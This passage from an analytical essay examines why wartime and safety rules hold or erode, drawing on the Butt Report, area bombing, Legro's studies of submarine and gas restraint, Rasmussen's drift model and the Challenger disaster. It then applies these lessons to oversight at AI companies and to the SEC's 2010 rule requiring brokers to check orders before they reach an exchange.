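Peirse was guessing, because nobody had checked systematically. In the summer of 1941 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, asked for a study, and David Bensusan-Butt of the War Cabinet secretariat carried it out. He examined about 650 photographs from 100 night raids flown between 2 June and 25 July, identified the place each one showed where he could, and compared this with what the crews had reported. He counted an aircraft as successful if it had come within five miles of its target. This was a generous test, since a circle with a five-mile radius covers more than 75 square miles.

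Of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked the target, one in three had got within five miles of it. The share was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany as a whole, and one in ten over the Ruhr, which was hazy and defended by guns. It was two in five at full moon and one in fifteen at new moon. About a third of the aircraft sent out had not claimed to attack, so about one in five of the whole force got within five miles.

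Senior officers objected. Peirse thought such inaccurate bombing could not have caused the damage he believed it had. His chief staff officer said the weather had been bad, the sample covered only a tenth of the sorties, and squadron commanders tended to give the cameras to the crews they trusted least. Butt admitted that nearly half of the photographs were not taken at the moment of bombing. The historian Richard Overy, in a talk printed in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 55* (2013), adds that the cameras were new and that crews had to work them by hand at the most dangerous point of the flight.

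These criticisms of the sample are fair, but the bombing was still inaccurate. In October 1941 Bomber Command's own research unit surveyed the previous three months and found that only 15 per cent of bombs had fallen within five miles of the target.

### The city becomes the target

Overy dates the RAF's move to area bombing, in which the aim is to destroy a district or a whole town, to a directive of 9 July 1941. That was before the Butt Report, which is usually said to have caused the change. He traces it instead to what the RAF had learned from German raids on Britain. British scientists who studied the previous winter's raids found that fire did most of the damage, and that a ton of bombs drove 293 people from their homes in central Birmingham but only 72 on its outskirts. Air Ministry staff then divided German cities into zones by population density, so as to put as many bombs as possible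 into the most crowded ones. This planning indicates that the inability to hit factories was not the RAF's only reason for area bombing.

Still, the July directive reflected the constraint. It told crews to attack railway targets around the Ruhr on moonlit nights, about a quarter of each month, and towns on the remaining nights. The planners had assumed an average aiming error of 600 yards in good moonlight and calculated that about 100 of every 600 bombs carried to a railway yard would hit it. A month later, Butt's figures showed that this assumption was wrong, which removed the argument for attacking railways on moonlit nights.

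On 14 February 1942, after a winter of limited raids, the Air Ministry issued a directive permitting Bomber Command to operate "without restriction". Bomber Command's main effort was to be "focussed on the morale of the enemy civil population", especially industrial workers. Essen, Duisburg, Düsseldorf and Cologne were at the top of the target list. The appendix mentioned what each town produced, and Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, worried that this might be misleading. He wrote the next day to make clear that the aiming points were "to be the built-up areas", not dockyards or aircraft factories.

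The timing fits poorly with a simple version of the view that rules return when technology improves. The Air Ministry resumed the offensive partly because a radio navigation aid called Gee was ready, and it expected the Germans to learn to jam Gee in about six months. Gee was the first real improvement in the RAF's ability to find its targets, and the RAF used it mainly to find cities, though the directive also named some oil, rubber and power plants in case Gee made precise attacks possible.

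### What accuracy changes

A standard formula for the chance that a single bomb hits its target helps to explain this:

P = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

Here r is the radius of the target, and CEP, the circular error probable, is the radius within which half of the bombs fall. The formula assumes that bombs scatter around the aiming point along the same bell curve in every direction. The share falling outside a radius r is then e^(−r²/2σ²), where σ measures the spread. This share is one half when r = CEP, and solving for σ and substituting the result gives the formula.

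If a factory building has a radius of 50 metres and the CEP is 1,000 metres, r/CEP is 0.05, its square is 0.0025, and P is about 0.17 per cent. With a CEP of 10 metres, r/CEP is 5 and its square is 25, so the chance of a miss is one in 2²⁵, or about one in 33 million. The number of bombs needed for an even chance of at least one hit is (CEP/r)², so cutting the CEP to a tenth cuts the number of bombs to a hundredth. The table adds a city with a radius of three kilometres.

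| CEP | Chance of hitting the building | Bombs for an even chance of one hit | Chance of hitting the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 m | 0.002% | 40,000 | 6% |
| 1,000 m | 0.17% | 400 | 99.8% |
| 100 m | 16% | 4 | almost 100% |
| 10 m | almost 100% | 1 | almost 100% |

The first row is roughly what Butt's overall result implies under this formula, though the formula fits poorly because crews who got lost did not scatter their bombs around the right place. A force with that error can hardly hit a city. With the error in the second row, it can hit a city nearly every time but still needs 400 bombs for an even chance of hitting the factory, and half of them will land more than a kilometre away. Attacking the building while sparing its neighbours becomes practical only in the last two rows.

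So an air force that improves from the first row to the second becomes far more dangerous to civilians but no more able to follow the rule in any useful sense. Wrage argues that something similar happened in the 1940s, when better accuracy and sturdier bombers made cities a more tempting target. The claim that the rule returns when technology improves therefore holds only if the technology improves past the point where the military target is easier to destroy by itself than along with everything around it.

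### Retaliation, and the fire-bombing of Japan

Inaccuracy does not fully explain Britain's move towards bombing cities, because its leaders began that move while many of them still thought their crews were hitting factories. On the night of 24 August 1940 German bombs fell on central London for the first time, and the next night Bomber Command attacked Berlin. Churchill suggested spreading bombs as widely as possible over German cities. The Air Staff resisted because it believed selective attacks were working. On 11 September Portal, then head of Bomber Command, proposed naming twenty German towns and bombing one of them indiscriminately after each indiscriminate raid on a British town.

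By 30 October 1940, ten months before the Butt Report, the Air Ministry had made civilian morale a main target alongside oil. It told crews to start fires and then bomb into them to stop fire brigades from putting them out.

This looks like the failure of reciprocity that The Spectator had feared. Wrage also thinks the rule held while both sides kept it and broke down quickly once one side was seen to break it. He cites two other factors, Britain's desperate position after the fall of France and a public that had little idea of what its air force was doing. As late as 1944, most people in Britain told pollsters that the raids were aimed only at military targets. Jeffrey Legro puts more weight on the kind of war Bomber Command had long prepared to fight. The constraint mattered most to what followed, because those in the Air Ministry who wanted to return to precise targets had no alternative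 to offer until the weapons improved.

Retaliation explains much less about Japan, which could not bomb American cities in return. The US Army Air Forces had also entered the war committed to precise daylight bombing, with the Norden bombsight to do it. Over Japan, cloud and very strong winds at high altitude spoiled their attacks on factories, and in March 1945 they began sending bombers in low at night with incendiaries. According to the official American survey, cited in Goddard and Larkin (2023), *‘The most humane of all weapons’*, the campaign dropped 160,000 tons of bombs and killed 333,000 people, about 100,000 of them in Tokyo in a single night.

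The Americans also faced an operating constraint, and they could have responded by bombing less, as the draft rules of 1923 would have required. They had better equipment than the British had in 1941 and were much closer to winning. Goddard and Larkin think that racism and a desire for revenge made the suffering of Japanese civilians easier for the American public to accept. Curtis LeMay, who commanded the raids, reported that their aim was to destroy industrial targets concentrated in the cities, not to bomb civilians indiscriminately.

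### Whether the same rule came back

LeMay's wording is important to Goddard and Larkin's argument, which reverses Wrage's sequence. Between the wars, they write, Americans disagreed about whether bombers should spare civilians at all, and some argued that terror would end wars sooner or prevent them. In the 1930s, instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama settled on a plan to cripple an enemy's economy by bombing a few vital targets, such as power grids and transport. The plan suited the Air Corps, which wanted independence from the Army's ground commanders. The new B-17 bomber and the Norden sight, which the Navy had developed for attacking ships, made the plan look possible. The officers then defended it in the moral language of their critics.

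On this account, the rule prevailed, but compliance came to be judged by whether the air force had followed a procedure for precise bombing rather than by whether civilians had died. After the firebombing of Dresden in February 1945, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked for photographs of the city to establish that the objectives had been "as usual, military in character". An air force that asks only this can follow every step of the norm and still fail to protect civilians, which is the norm's function.

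The objection is convincing for the 1940s but not for the 1990s, when bombing killed far fewer civilians. Wrage cites a Human Rights Watch count of between 488 and 527 civilians killed in NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, and a figure of about 3,000 for the 1991 Gulf War. Guided weapons made up fewer than one in ten of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft dropped in 1991, and about a third of those that NATO dropped in 1999. Both death tolls are tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands killed in Germany and Japan, and it would be unreasonable to call that only a change of procedure.

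But the comparison between the two later wars is weaker evidence that accuracy protects civilians than it seems. NATO dropped roughly a tenth as many bombs and missiles over Kosovo as American aircraft had dropped in 1991, and killed about a sixth as many civilians, so the more accurate campaign killed more civilians per weapon. Most of the bombs of 1991 fell on troops in the desert, while many of those of 1999 fell on bridges and buildings in or near towns, so the higher rate is not evidence that guidance made bombs more dangerous. It does suggest that commanders use some of the gain in accuracy to attack targets they would once have left alone. A fair test would compare guided and unguided attacks on similar targets, which is not possible with totals for whole wars.

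The order of events also suggests that technology was not the main cause of the rule's revival. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions restricted attacks to military objectives in 1977, when most bombs were still unguided. Goddard and Larkin report that other scholars give much of the credit for the revival to public anger over American bombing in Korea and Vietnam. These scholars give technology a narrower role, which one of them, Ward Thomas, describes as "removing a possible excuse for being bad". That seems about right, since governments had already restored the rule in writing, and precision then made breaking it much harder to defend.

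Baker (2023), in *To Bomb or Not To Bomb*, a student thesis at Boston College, compares technology with other explanations across a century of wars. She finds that enforcement, especially by actors other than the leading power, best explains when the norm against bombing civilians was strong. Part of this result comes from her method, because she measures a norm's strength partly by how firmly states and organisations criticise or punish violations, which is close to what she means by enforcement. She also counts only the deliberate bombing of civilians, so her test leaves out accidental deaths, where accuracy should matter most. Her conclusion is more persuasive as a warning that the ability to comply does not ensure compliance. Russia, for example, has guided missiles and has fired them at Ukrainian cities and power stations since 2022.

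When a government does want to comply, greater accuracy also raises the standard it has to meet. Wrage reports that in Kosovo, military lawyers checked each proposed target against the laws of war and the allies' limits, and inspection teams examined the sites of strikes that had missed. Only one civilian died in the first week, but by the fourth week the campaign had a reputation for repeated errors.

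In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. American officials said they had mistaken it for a Yugoslav government building, but many people in China refused to believe that such precise weapons could have hit the wrong place by accident. The bombs landed where their crew aimed them. The error was in choosing the target, so more accurate bombs would not have prevented it. Armies now also use AI in choosing targets.

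## Poison gas and the view that organisations decide, not constraints

Between the world wars, governments condemned three ways of fighting as inhumane: sinking merchant ships without warning, bombing civilians, and using poison gas. When war came in 1939, the submarine rules gave way within weeks and the bombing rules within a year. The rule against gas held between the armies in Europe until the end, although they had stocks of it and expected to need them. (It held only in combat, and only there. Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas in its camps, and Japan used gas in China.)

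One explanation is that an army can do without gas, whereas a submarine cannot search a ship without surfacing. Legro (1994) argues instead, in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, that each armed service had settled beliefs about the right way to win a war, and that a rule tended to survive where the forbidden weapon did not suit those beliefs. He makes the case at length in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), using German, British, American and Soviet documents. If he is right, operating constraints matter less than they seem to, because two organisations with the same constraint may treat the same rule differently.

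### Legro's comparison

Legro compares Britain and Germany while they were at war with each other, so differences in what was at stake cannot explain the results. He looks mostly at accidents, such as bombs dropped on the wrong city or gas leaking from a damaged ship. A government can treat such an event as a mistake if it wants to keep the rule, or use it as an excuse to abandon the rule.

He uses "organisational culture" to mean the assumptions and beliefs that guide how an organisation deals with the outside world and runs itself. In an armed service, the important ones concern how to fight. They last because the service promotes people who share them and spends its money on methods that fit them. The favoured methods then look more practical than the neglected ones, partly because they have been funded. An operating constraint can therefore result partly from the organisation's own choices.

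If military usefulness decided the matter, states would break a rule when they gained more than they lost by it. Planners in 1939 thought all three kinds of warfare useful, which would suggest that all three rules should have failed. Usefulness also does badly country by country:

- Germany began the war with about 26 ocean-going submarines, and Dönitz thought he needed 300. Breaking the rules early promised little and risked angering the United States.
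- Britain had expected for years to fight Japan, an island country that lived by shipping, and could not afford enough battleships to do it. Its navy still gave no serious thought to a submarine blockade.
- In May 1940 Churchill thought Germany stronger in the air and opposed unrestricted bombing for that reason, yet Britain was first to bomb the other's homeland.
- British tests in December 1939 found gas "a potential weapon of great value", and neither side used it.

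The gas rule outlasted the rules on submarines and bombing, which is nearly the reverse of what fear of the enemy would predict. When surprise gives a large advantage, each side worries that the other will strike first, and may strike first itself. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Gas worked best as a surprise, so this fear should have broken the gas rule. A submarine commander or an air force lost little by waiting to find out what the enemy had done, so the other two rules should have lasted longer.

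Legro also tests an older theory that all military organisations want freedom of action, prefer to attack and use whatever they have practised with. The table gives his scoring but leaves out the British submarine Triton, which sank another British submarine by mistake in the first weeks of the war.

| Case | Fear of a first strike | Habits common to all militaries | Culture of the service | What happened at first |
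|---|---|---|---|---|
| German submarines | Restraint | Escalation | Escalation | Escalation |
| British submarines | Restraint | Escalation | Restraint | Restraint |
| German bombing | Restraint | Escalation | Restraint | Restraint |
| British bombing | Restraint | Escalation | Escalation | Escalation |
| German gas | Escalation | Escalation | Restraint | Restraint |
| British gas | Escalation | Escalation | Restraint | Restraint |

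In a later article, *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), he considered whether the best-made rules survive. The submarine rule was precise and was set out in a treaty, while no treaty on bombing was in force. Yet the submarine rule broke down first, so he again concluded that the armed services' beliefs explained more than the quality of the rules did.

### The German navy and Bomber Command

On the evening of 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner Athenia off Ireland and killed 112 people. Its commander, Lemp, had orders to follow the cruiser rules, and Dönitz had repeated those orders by radio that day. Lemp said he had taken the ship for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro writes that the ship had its lights on and was not zigzagging, that the evening was clear, and that U-30 came close enough for its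 crew to see that the liner had no guns.

Dönitz had taught his captains to be aggressive and never to miss a chance, and he had built their training around attacks on trade. They did not receive instructions on how to follow the rules until the eve of war. Hitler and the head of the navy refused to believe that a German submarine had sunk the liner, but Dönitz thought one of his might well have done it.

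Later that month a member of the naval staff suggested giving "silent approval" to attacks on darkened ships in areas where only British vessels sailed. Captains would have to write in their war diaries that they had mistaken the victims for warships. Dönitz testified after the war that the navy never sent out such an order, though one of his biographers says this was its policy.

British naval officers believed that battleships decided wars at sea and that submarines were for weaker countries. In December 1939 the British submarine Salmon met the German liner Bremen at 2,000 yards. Salmon surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, but a German aircraft drove the submarine away. Salmon's captain reported that he had considered himself "bound by international law". But the Bremen was serving as a troopship, so he could have torpedoed her lawfully.

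Culture seems to explain which navy broke the rule first better than it explains which navies still kept it a year later. British restraint has a simpler explanation. The surface fleet had already cleared much of Germany's trade from the sea, so British submarines gave up little by obeying. Britain itself dropped the restrictions against Germany in the spring of 1940. The American navy also fits the theory badly. Legro says it neglected the submarine between the wars much as the British did, yet it ordered unrestricted attacks within hours of Pearl Harbor.

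In the air, the roles were reversed, with Britain escalating and Germany holding back. British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May 1940, possibly by accident, and four days later the British government approved a bombing campaign. Germany had made clear that its restraint depended on Britain's, but it did not retaliate. Hitler reportedly thought that someone had panicked in the battle for France, or that the RAF had acted on its own. Planners in the Luftwaffe, the German air force, ranked destroying enemy air power first, helping the army and navy second, and anything like strategic bombing last. They required heavy bombers to be able to dive, which made the aircraft worse at bombing cities.

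In August 1940, twelve German aircraft overshot factories and refineries east of London and bombed the city, killing four people. Hitler had forbidden such raids and had the crews sent to the infantry. Churchill responded by bombing Berlin. Legro thinks Churchill may have known that the London raid was a mistake, and finds that he had already asked in July about bombing Berlin, with 1 September as the planning date.

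Churchill had long doubted that bombing could break a nation's will, but by July 1940 he saw no way to win except "an absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers". Legro credits the RAF with changing his mind. Hugh Trenchard, its chief for most of the 1920s, had claimed that bombing did twenty times as much damage to morale as to material. He was known for keeping only officers who agreed with him, and the RAF founded colleges that spread the doctrine. When Churchill became prime minister, his air advisers recommended strategic bombing, which their force was better prepared to do than anything else.

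This underrates Britain's position after the fall of France, when it had no army on the Continent and bombers were the obvious way to reach Germany. Legro correctly answers that the same aircraft could have attacked the German invasion fleet or helped in the Atlantic, but neither would have struck Germany itself. The Luftwaffe's preferences did not restrain it for long either, since it spent the following winter bombing British cities.

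His argument is stronger on what each service had prepared. The bombing inaccuracy that the Butt Report exposed was a real constraint, but a service that expected bombing to work mainly through its effect on morale had little reason to measure its accuracy before the war.

### The forces that stocked gas

Britain and Germany had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas, and in 1939 they exchanged pledges not to use it first. Each prepared for the other to break its pledge, and both soon had grounds to say that the other had done so.

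In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed several German soldiers. The German command assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered the attack. General Halder, the German army's chief of staff, stopped the foreign ministry from publicising it. In the summer of 1941 German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard burns. The command decided that there was not enough objective evidence of gas attacks, though it accepted that somebody might have dropped a single gas bomb.

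At Anzio, in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied depot and released a cloud of gas that drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart, who believed him, that the release was an accident. In April 1945, with Germany collapsing, an accident at a chemical depot contaminated the land for twenty kilometres around. The German military recommended telling the Allies where the stocks were, so that nobody would mistake another leak for an attack, but Hitler refused.

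The British behaved in much the same way. Late in 1940 the commander in the Middle East heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia and proposed threatening retaliation. The War Office refused and ordered that if Italy did use gas, "publicity should not (repeat not) be given to the fact".

In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the harbour at Bari and hit an American ship, the John Harvey, which was carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in case Germany used gas first. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, and Legro attributes many of the deaths to the contaminated water and air. The Allies censored the medical reports. Legro contrasts this with the handful of deaths in London that led to a raid on Berlin, but Bari is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the gas was the Allies' own and they had good reason to hide it whatever they thought of gas as a weapon.

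Neither the British nor the German army liked gas. British officers remembered that in the First World War it had brought civilian chemists into their business and complicated the battlefield. The British army put its director of artillery in charge of gas, and Legro writes that artillerymen seemed to care more about their horses than about technical equipment. The RAF had more use for gas but did not want to give up money or bomb loads for it. German officers planned to win by breaking through quickly and surrounding the enemy. Gas slowed movement, clogged supply lines and needed central control, whereas the German army left many decisions to commanders on the spot.

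### Other reasons for not using gas

Much of the British evidence seems to show fear of gas warfare. The army ignored reports of Japanese gas attacks in 1942 because it thought India could not withstand such attacks. When Churchill promised Stalin to retaliate if Germany used gas against Soviet troops, the chiefs of staff were alarmed that the promise might start a gas war. Legro's test covers only the fear that makes a state strike first, but Scharre and Lamberth emphasise fear of retaliation, which discourages a state from doing so.

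Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, report that historians largely agree on three reasons gas was not used: warnings of retaliation, public and official abhorrence backed by the Geneva Protocol, and forces that were not ready to use it. They accept that retaliation mattered but doubt that it was enough. The United States did not use gas on the Japanese troops dug into caves on the Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective and where, they say, there was no threat of retaliation in kind. Fear of being bombed also did not stop countries from bombing cities. They therefore think the stigma against gas had already led people to dread it more than fire. They argue that the forces' unreadiness also needs explaining, and they attribute it to legal and moral opposition that had kept armies from adopting gas as an ordinary weapon.

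The stigma did not stop General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, from proposing to use chemical weapons against the Japanese in 1945. Dolan (2013) examines his proposal in *Unthinkable and Tragic* and argues that a taboo may no longer restrain individuals when it conflicts with another norm they feel bound by. Japan surrendered that summer, so the American record of restraint in the Pacific is partly due to when the war ended.

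A sceptic can also say that gas was not worth the trouble. Price and Tannenwald reply that military establishments judged it useful on many occasions. Legro's distinction between culture and usefulness is hard to draw here, because "gas slows an advance" is both a fact about gas and a belief of the German army. One way to separate them is to look at cases where circumstances changed and beliefs did not. By 1944 Germany was on the defensive, and planners thought gas suited an army that wanted to slow its enemy. Germany still held back, but fear of Allied bombers could also explain that. A British case from the same year supports Legro more. India was no longer in danger, yet the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence that Japan had used gas.

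Schelling's point about clear lines also applies, since "no gas" is much easier to agree on than "no gas near civilians". But the clarity of the line cannot be the whole explanation, because the Poles used gas at Jasło and German officers chose to overlook it.

In Legro's table, the cultural account is right in all six cases. A theory with no merit would manage that by luck once in 64 tries (0.5⁶), or once in 32 if the two gas cases count as one. They nearly do, since either side would have retaliated if the other had used gas. Both figures assume that Legro judged each culture without knowing the outcome, but he did know it. Some of the judgments are also close. The German navy had a strong battleship tradition as well as a submarine one, and the historian Williamson Murray thinks the Luftwaffe did emphasise strategic bombing. Deciding those two cases the other way would reduce the score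 to four out of six. So the comparison cannot establish how much culture mattered relative to fear or usefulness. But it is strong evidence against the idea that a constraint settles the outcome by itself, because British and German submarines were about equally fragile in the autumn of 1939, yet their commanders treated liners differently.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

Lemp's navy had never much wanted the cruiser rules. But many safety norms fail in organisations that believe in them, without anyone deciding to give them up. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial accidents, modelled how this happens.

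He pictured the ways of doing a job as points in a space with three boundaries. The first is the cost above which the organisation fails. The second is the heaviest workload people will put up with. The third is the limit of safe performance, and crossing it can cause an accident.

Inside these boundaries people have some freedom, and they constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Rasmussen compared this to the random motion of particles in a fluid. The variations do not cancel out, because managers favour whatever is cheaper and workers favour whatever takes less effort. The first pressure moves practice away from the first boundary and the second moves it away from the second, so practice moves towards the third.

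People notice the first two boundaries early, through the accounts and their own tiredness, but they may not notice the third at all. A well-designed system has several layers of protection, so when somebody skips one check, the others still prevent an accident. The shortcut looks harmless and becomes normal. Meanwhile, someone responsible for a different layer may be taking their own shortcut for equally good local reasons. An accident happens when a small, ordinary variation occurs while all the layers are weak.

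One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. People in ship design, harbour design, cargo handling and scheduling had each made choices that were sensible for their own part of the work, but none of them could see how the choices combined.

He noted that workers can stop a workplace without striking by obeying all the rules. Some departure from procedure is therefore part of how work gets done, and he did not conclude that people should follow every rule to the letter. He recommended making the real limit of safety visible to the people near it and teaching them to recover when they get too close. Campaigns for more caution counteract the pressures of cost and effort for a while, but those pressures remain when the campaign ends.

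A rule lost in this way was only burdensome to follow, which is the third grade of infeasibility. No single step away from the rule is worth opposing, and after enough of them the organisation has abandoned it without anyone having argued that it was unworkable.

### How NASA came to accept a known fault

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Rubber rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets had let hot gas escape.

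Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had known about the problem with the rings for years. The design assumed that hot gas would never damage them. When a ring came back eroded from the second shuttle flight, in 1981, the engineers investigated, calculated that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal, and noted that each joint had a second ring as a backup. They classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. Later flights brought more damage, which they investigated, analysed and accepted in the same way. Each time they compared the new damage with what they had already accepted, so they came to accept more damage. By the summer of 1985 the problem was serious enough that NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, which its managers then waived flight by flight.

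On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged their data, which were thin, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. In earlier reviews engineers had needed to show that a flight was safe, but that night they had to prove that it was unsafe.

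After years of studying the documents, Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed the required procedures, including the reviews and paperwork. She had expected to find, as many people had concluded, that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. She called what happened the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to treat as normal what it would once have treated as a warning. Schedule and budget mattered because, long before that evening, they had shaped what everyone considered reasonable. Information also got lost on the way up because each level passed on a shorter, more confident summary.

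A weakness of her account is that investigators look for drift after a disaster and nearly always find some. Many organisations live with known faults for decades without an accident, but people rarely write about them. Legro's design is better in this respect because he includes the liner that nobody torpedoed and the use of gas that drew no retaliation. Still, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after years of accepting that foam came off the fuel tank and struck the spacecraft. The investigators, whom Vaughan assisted, found much the same pattern as before.

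### What to look for in an AI company

Anyone who takes this view of a company that builds AI systems would ask about its staff before asking how fast its agents run.

It matters who can delay a release. Thiokol's engineers could object, but people with a launch to carry out made the decision. At an AI company, the head of testing may be able to stop a release or only advise against it, and the person who decides may also have promised the date. It matters just as much whether a release goes ahead or waits when the tests are inconclusive, because in practice either those who want to release or those who object will bear the burden of proof.

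Rewards are harder to see from outside. Trenchard shaped the RAF largely by choosing whom to keep. In a company, it would help to know what happened to the last few people who delayed something, and whether anyone has ever been promoted for doing so. Punishments are informative too. Germany sent the crews who bombed London by mistake to the infantry, while Lemp received only a mild rebuke, and other captains could infer which rule their superiors cared about.

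Keeping records of exceptions is not enough, since NASA wrote its waivers down. A useful record names the person who granted the exception, gives an expiry date, and compares the present state with the original standard instead of with the previous exception. Somebody also has to add up the exceptions across departments, or the company will repeat what happened at Zeebrugge. An inspector should also remember the German staff officer's proposal about war diaries, because people can write a log to fit the rule.

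Legro recommended that civilian experts, with authority from the top of government, review the armed forces' operational plans and the assumptions behind them. He was not very hopeful, because outsiders who stay only four years have trouble getting even explicit orders obeyed. A company's outside reviewers would probably have the same trouble.

One can also test this view by comparing two companies with similar models and the same competitors. If organisations decide, the companies should supervise their agents quite differently, and the differences should last. They should end up with much the same arrangements, whatever their founders believed, if speed and volume decide.

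## High-speed trading and the view that safeguards can be built into the machine

The cruiser rules always depended on the people in the submarine, because a torpedo could not examine a ship's papers. An order to buy shares is easier to check, because it is little more than a few numbers that a program can compare with a limit. Some people therefore think that when a machine works too fast for anyone to supervise, engineers should build the supervision into the machine. Their best example is the American stock market, where firms send orders by computer faster than any person could follow. Since 2011, the law has required brokers there to have a program check each order before it reaches an exchange.

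The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), imposed this requirement because some brokers had been dropping such checks to gain speed. Until then, the history fits the view that people give up a rule that hinders a technology.

### Why microseconds matter

A high-speed trading firm often has standing offers to buy and sell on several exchanges at once. When the price moves, the firm has to withdraw its old offers before a rival trades against them. Exchanges generally fill orders at the same price in the order they arrive, so a firm that reacts even a few microseconds (millionths of a second) after a rival may get nothing.

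Firms therefore paid to shorten every part of an order's journey. The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) cites an estimate that every 100 miles between a firm's computer and the exchange adds about a millisecond, or 1,000 microseconds. Many exchanges rented out space next to their own machines. One research firm estimated that algorithmic trading grew from 30 per cent of American share trading in 2005 to about 70 per cent in 2009.

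### Trading under a broker's name

Only registered brokers and dealers can be members of an American stock exchange, so a hedge fund has to trade through one. Traditionally, its orders passed through the broker's computers, which could check for orders that the client couldn't afford or that looked like mistakes. Under an arrangement called sponsored access, the client instead connects directly to the exchange and marks its orders with the broker's identification code, which Mary Schapiro, then chairman of the SEC, called a special "pass".

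Some of these connections still run through a filter. Unfiltered or "naked" access has no filter, and the broker may not know what its client is doing until after the trades have happened, even though it is legally responsible for them.

In *Land of Sponsored Access*, written at about the time the SEC was considering a rule, Sang Lee of the research firm Aite Group compared the delays. Lee put the industry average at 4,000 to 8,000 microseconds for orders that went through a broker's own systems. Filtered sponsored access from a computer beside the exchange took 550 to 750 microseconds, and naked access took 250 to 350. The checks took about 125 microseconds, so clients who chose naked access usually saved more time than the checks took.

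Crossing Wall Street's *“Naked Access” now 38% of U.S. Trading* (2009) quotes a Reuters report on Aite's estimate that naked access had grown from 9 per cent of American share trading in 2005 to 38 per cent. The figure is uncertain, as Lime Brokerage, a broker that opposed naked access, told the SEC that the share might be anywhere from 10 to 38 per cent. Filtered access was slower and cost more, and according to elEconomista it had grown only slightly in four years, so clients who could choose seem to have preferred brokers who did not check their orders.

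Some firms also removed checks from their own systems. The futures broker MF Global had removed trade limits to speed up trading, and in February 2008 it lost $141.5 million when a rogue trader placed orders outside normal hours. The Chicago Fed also describes a 2003 case in which an employee who had nothing to do with algorithms switched one on at an American trading firm. The firm became insolvent in 16 seconds and took 47 minutes to notice.

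### Why the SEC required the checks

The SEC proposed Rule 15c3-5 in January 2010 and adopted it in November. In its release explaining the rule, the SEC (2010) gave the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20 a share. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Someone reading reports of completed trades would be too late to prevent this, so the SEC concluded that checks on orders had to be automatic and happen before the orders reached the exchange.

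It also gave real examples. On 30 September 2008, many mistaken orders from a single firm drove Google's shares down by as much as 93 per cent. A year later, the broker Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million caused by another broker that traded through it and far exceeded its credit limits.

Some brokers still refused to offer naked access because they thought it too dangerous. The SEC feared that competition would eventually force them to offer it anyway. A rule that applied to all brokers would remove that pressure.

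Nearly all of the 47 letters the SEC received supported its aim, but many objected to parts of the plan. The most serious objection was about delay. One letter said that sending orders through a broker's checks would make some small firms' algorithms useless and end their business. The SEC conceded that the rule would slow orders, might limit trading by smaller firms, and could reduce the number of people willing to buy and sell. It judged that preventing a disorderly market outweighed these drawbacks.

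Speed in trading is valuable mainly relative to rivals, so a delay that affects every firm does less harm than one that affects a single firm. If everybody's orders take 100 microseconds longer, the fastest firm is still the fastest. Wedbush Securities, a broker, argued in its letter that putting filters on all orders would remove the "speed differential" and encourage firms to use the filters. In submarine warfare, by contrast, a boat that surfaced to give a warning was in danger however many other boats did the same. The trading delay was not quite equal, though, because a large firm could afford a faster filter than a small one.

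Other commenters said the rule would cost far more than the SEC thought. Several estimated that the technology would cost a single broker $500,000 to more than $2 million a year. The SEC had estimated an average of about $83,000 per broker to start and $82,000 a year afterwards, or roughly $114 million and $113 million for all 1,375 brokers. It replied that its figures were averages and that most brokers already had most of the controls. That is plausible, but it makes the average a poor guide to costs for brokers who had to build a system from nothing.

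Lee reports that supporters of naked access argued that the existing safeguards were enough, since brokers investigated clients before connecting them, clients ran their own checks, and exchanges could monitor the trading. The SEC answered that a client in charge of its own limits "would be policing itself". The rule therefore requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control of the checks. A broker may buy software from an independent supplier or use an exchange's tools, but it remains responsible for the result. It may hand over some of the legal checks, but not the financial ones, to a client that is a registered broker and knows the final customer better.

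Checking orders was only a burden for most brokers, which is the third grade of infeasibility. It came closer to the second grade for a few small firms, because their business depended on the microseconds that the checks took. The SEC let those businesses fail rather than exempt them.

The main part of the rule took effect on 14 July 2011 with little fuss. In *Not Much Ado About …*, A-Team Insight inferred that most firms had found a way to comply, but added "whatever compliance means" because it thought the rule's text was rather vague.

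### How a pre-trade check works

The rule asks for controls that are "reasonably designed" and leaves the details to each broker, so systems differ. A typical one takes an order through these steps:

1. *Credit limit.* The program adds the new order to what the client has already bought or ordered and compares the total with a limit that the broker set in advance.
2. *Price and size.* It rejects an order whose price is too far from the current market price, or whose size is too large.
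3. *Duplicates.* It compares the order with the client's other recent orders, to catch an algorithm that is stuck and repeating itself.
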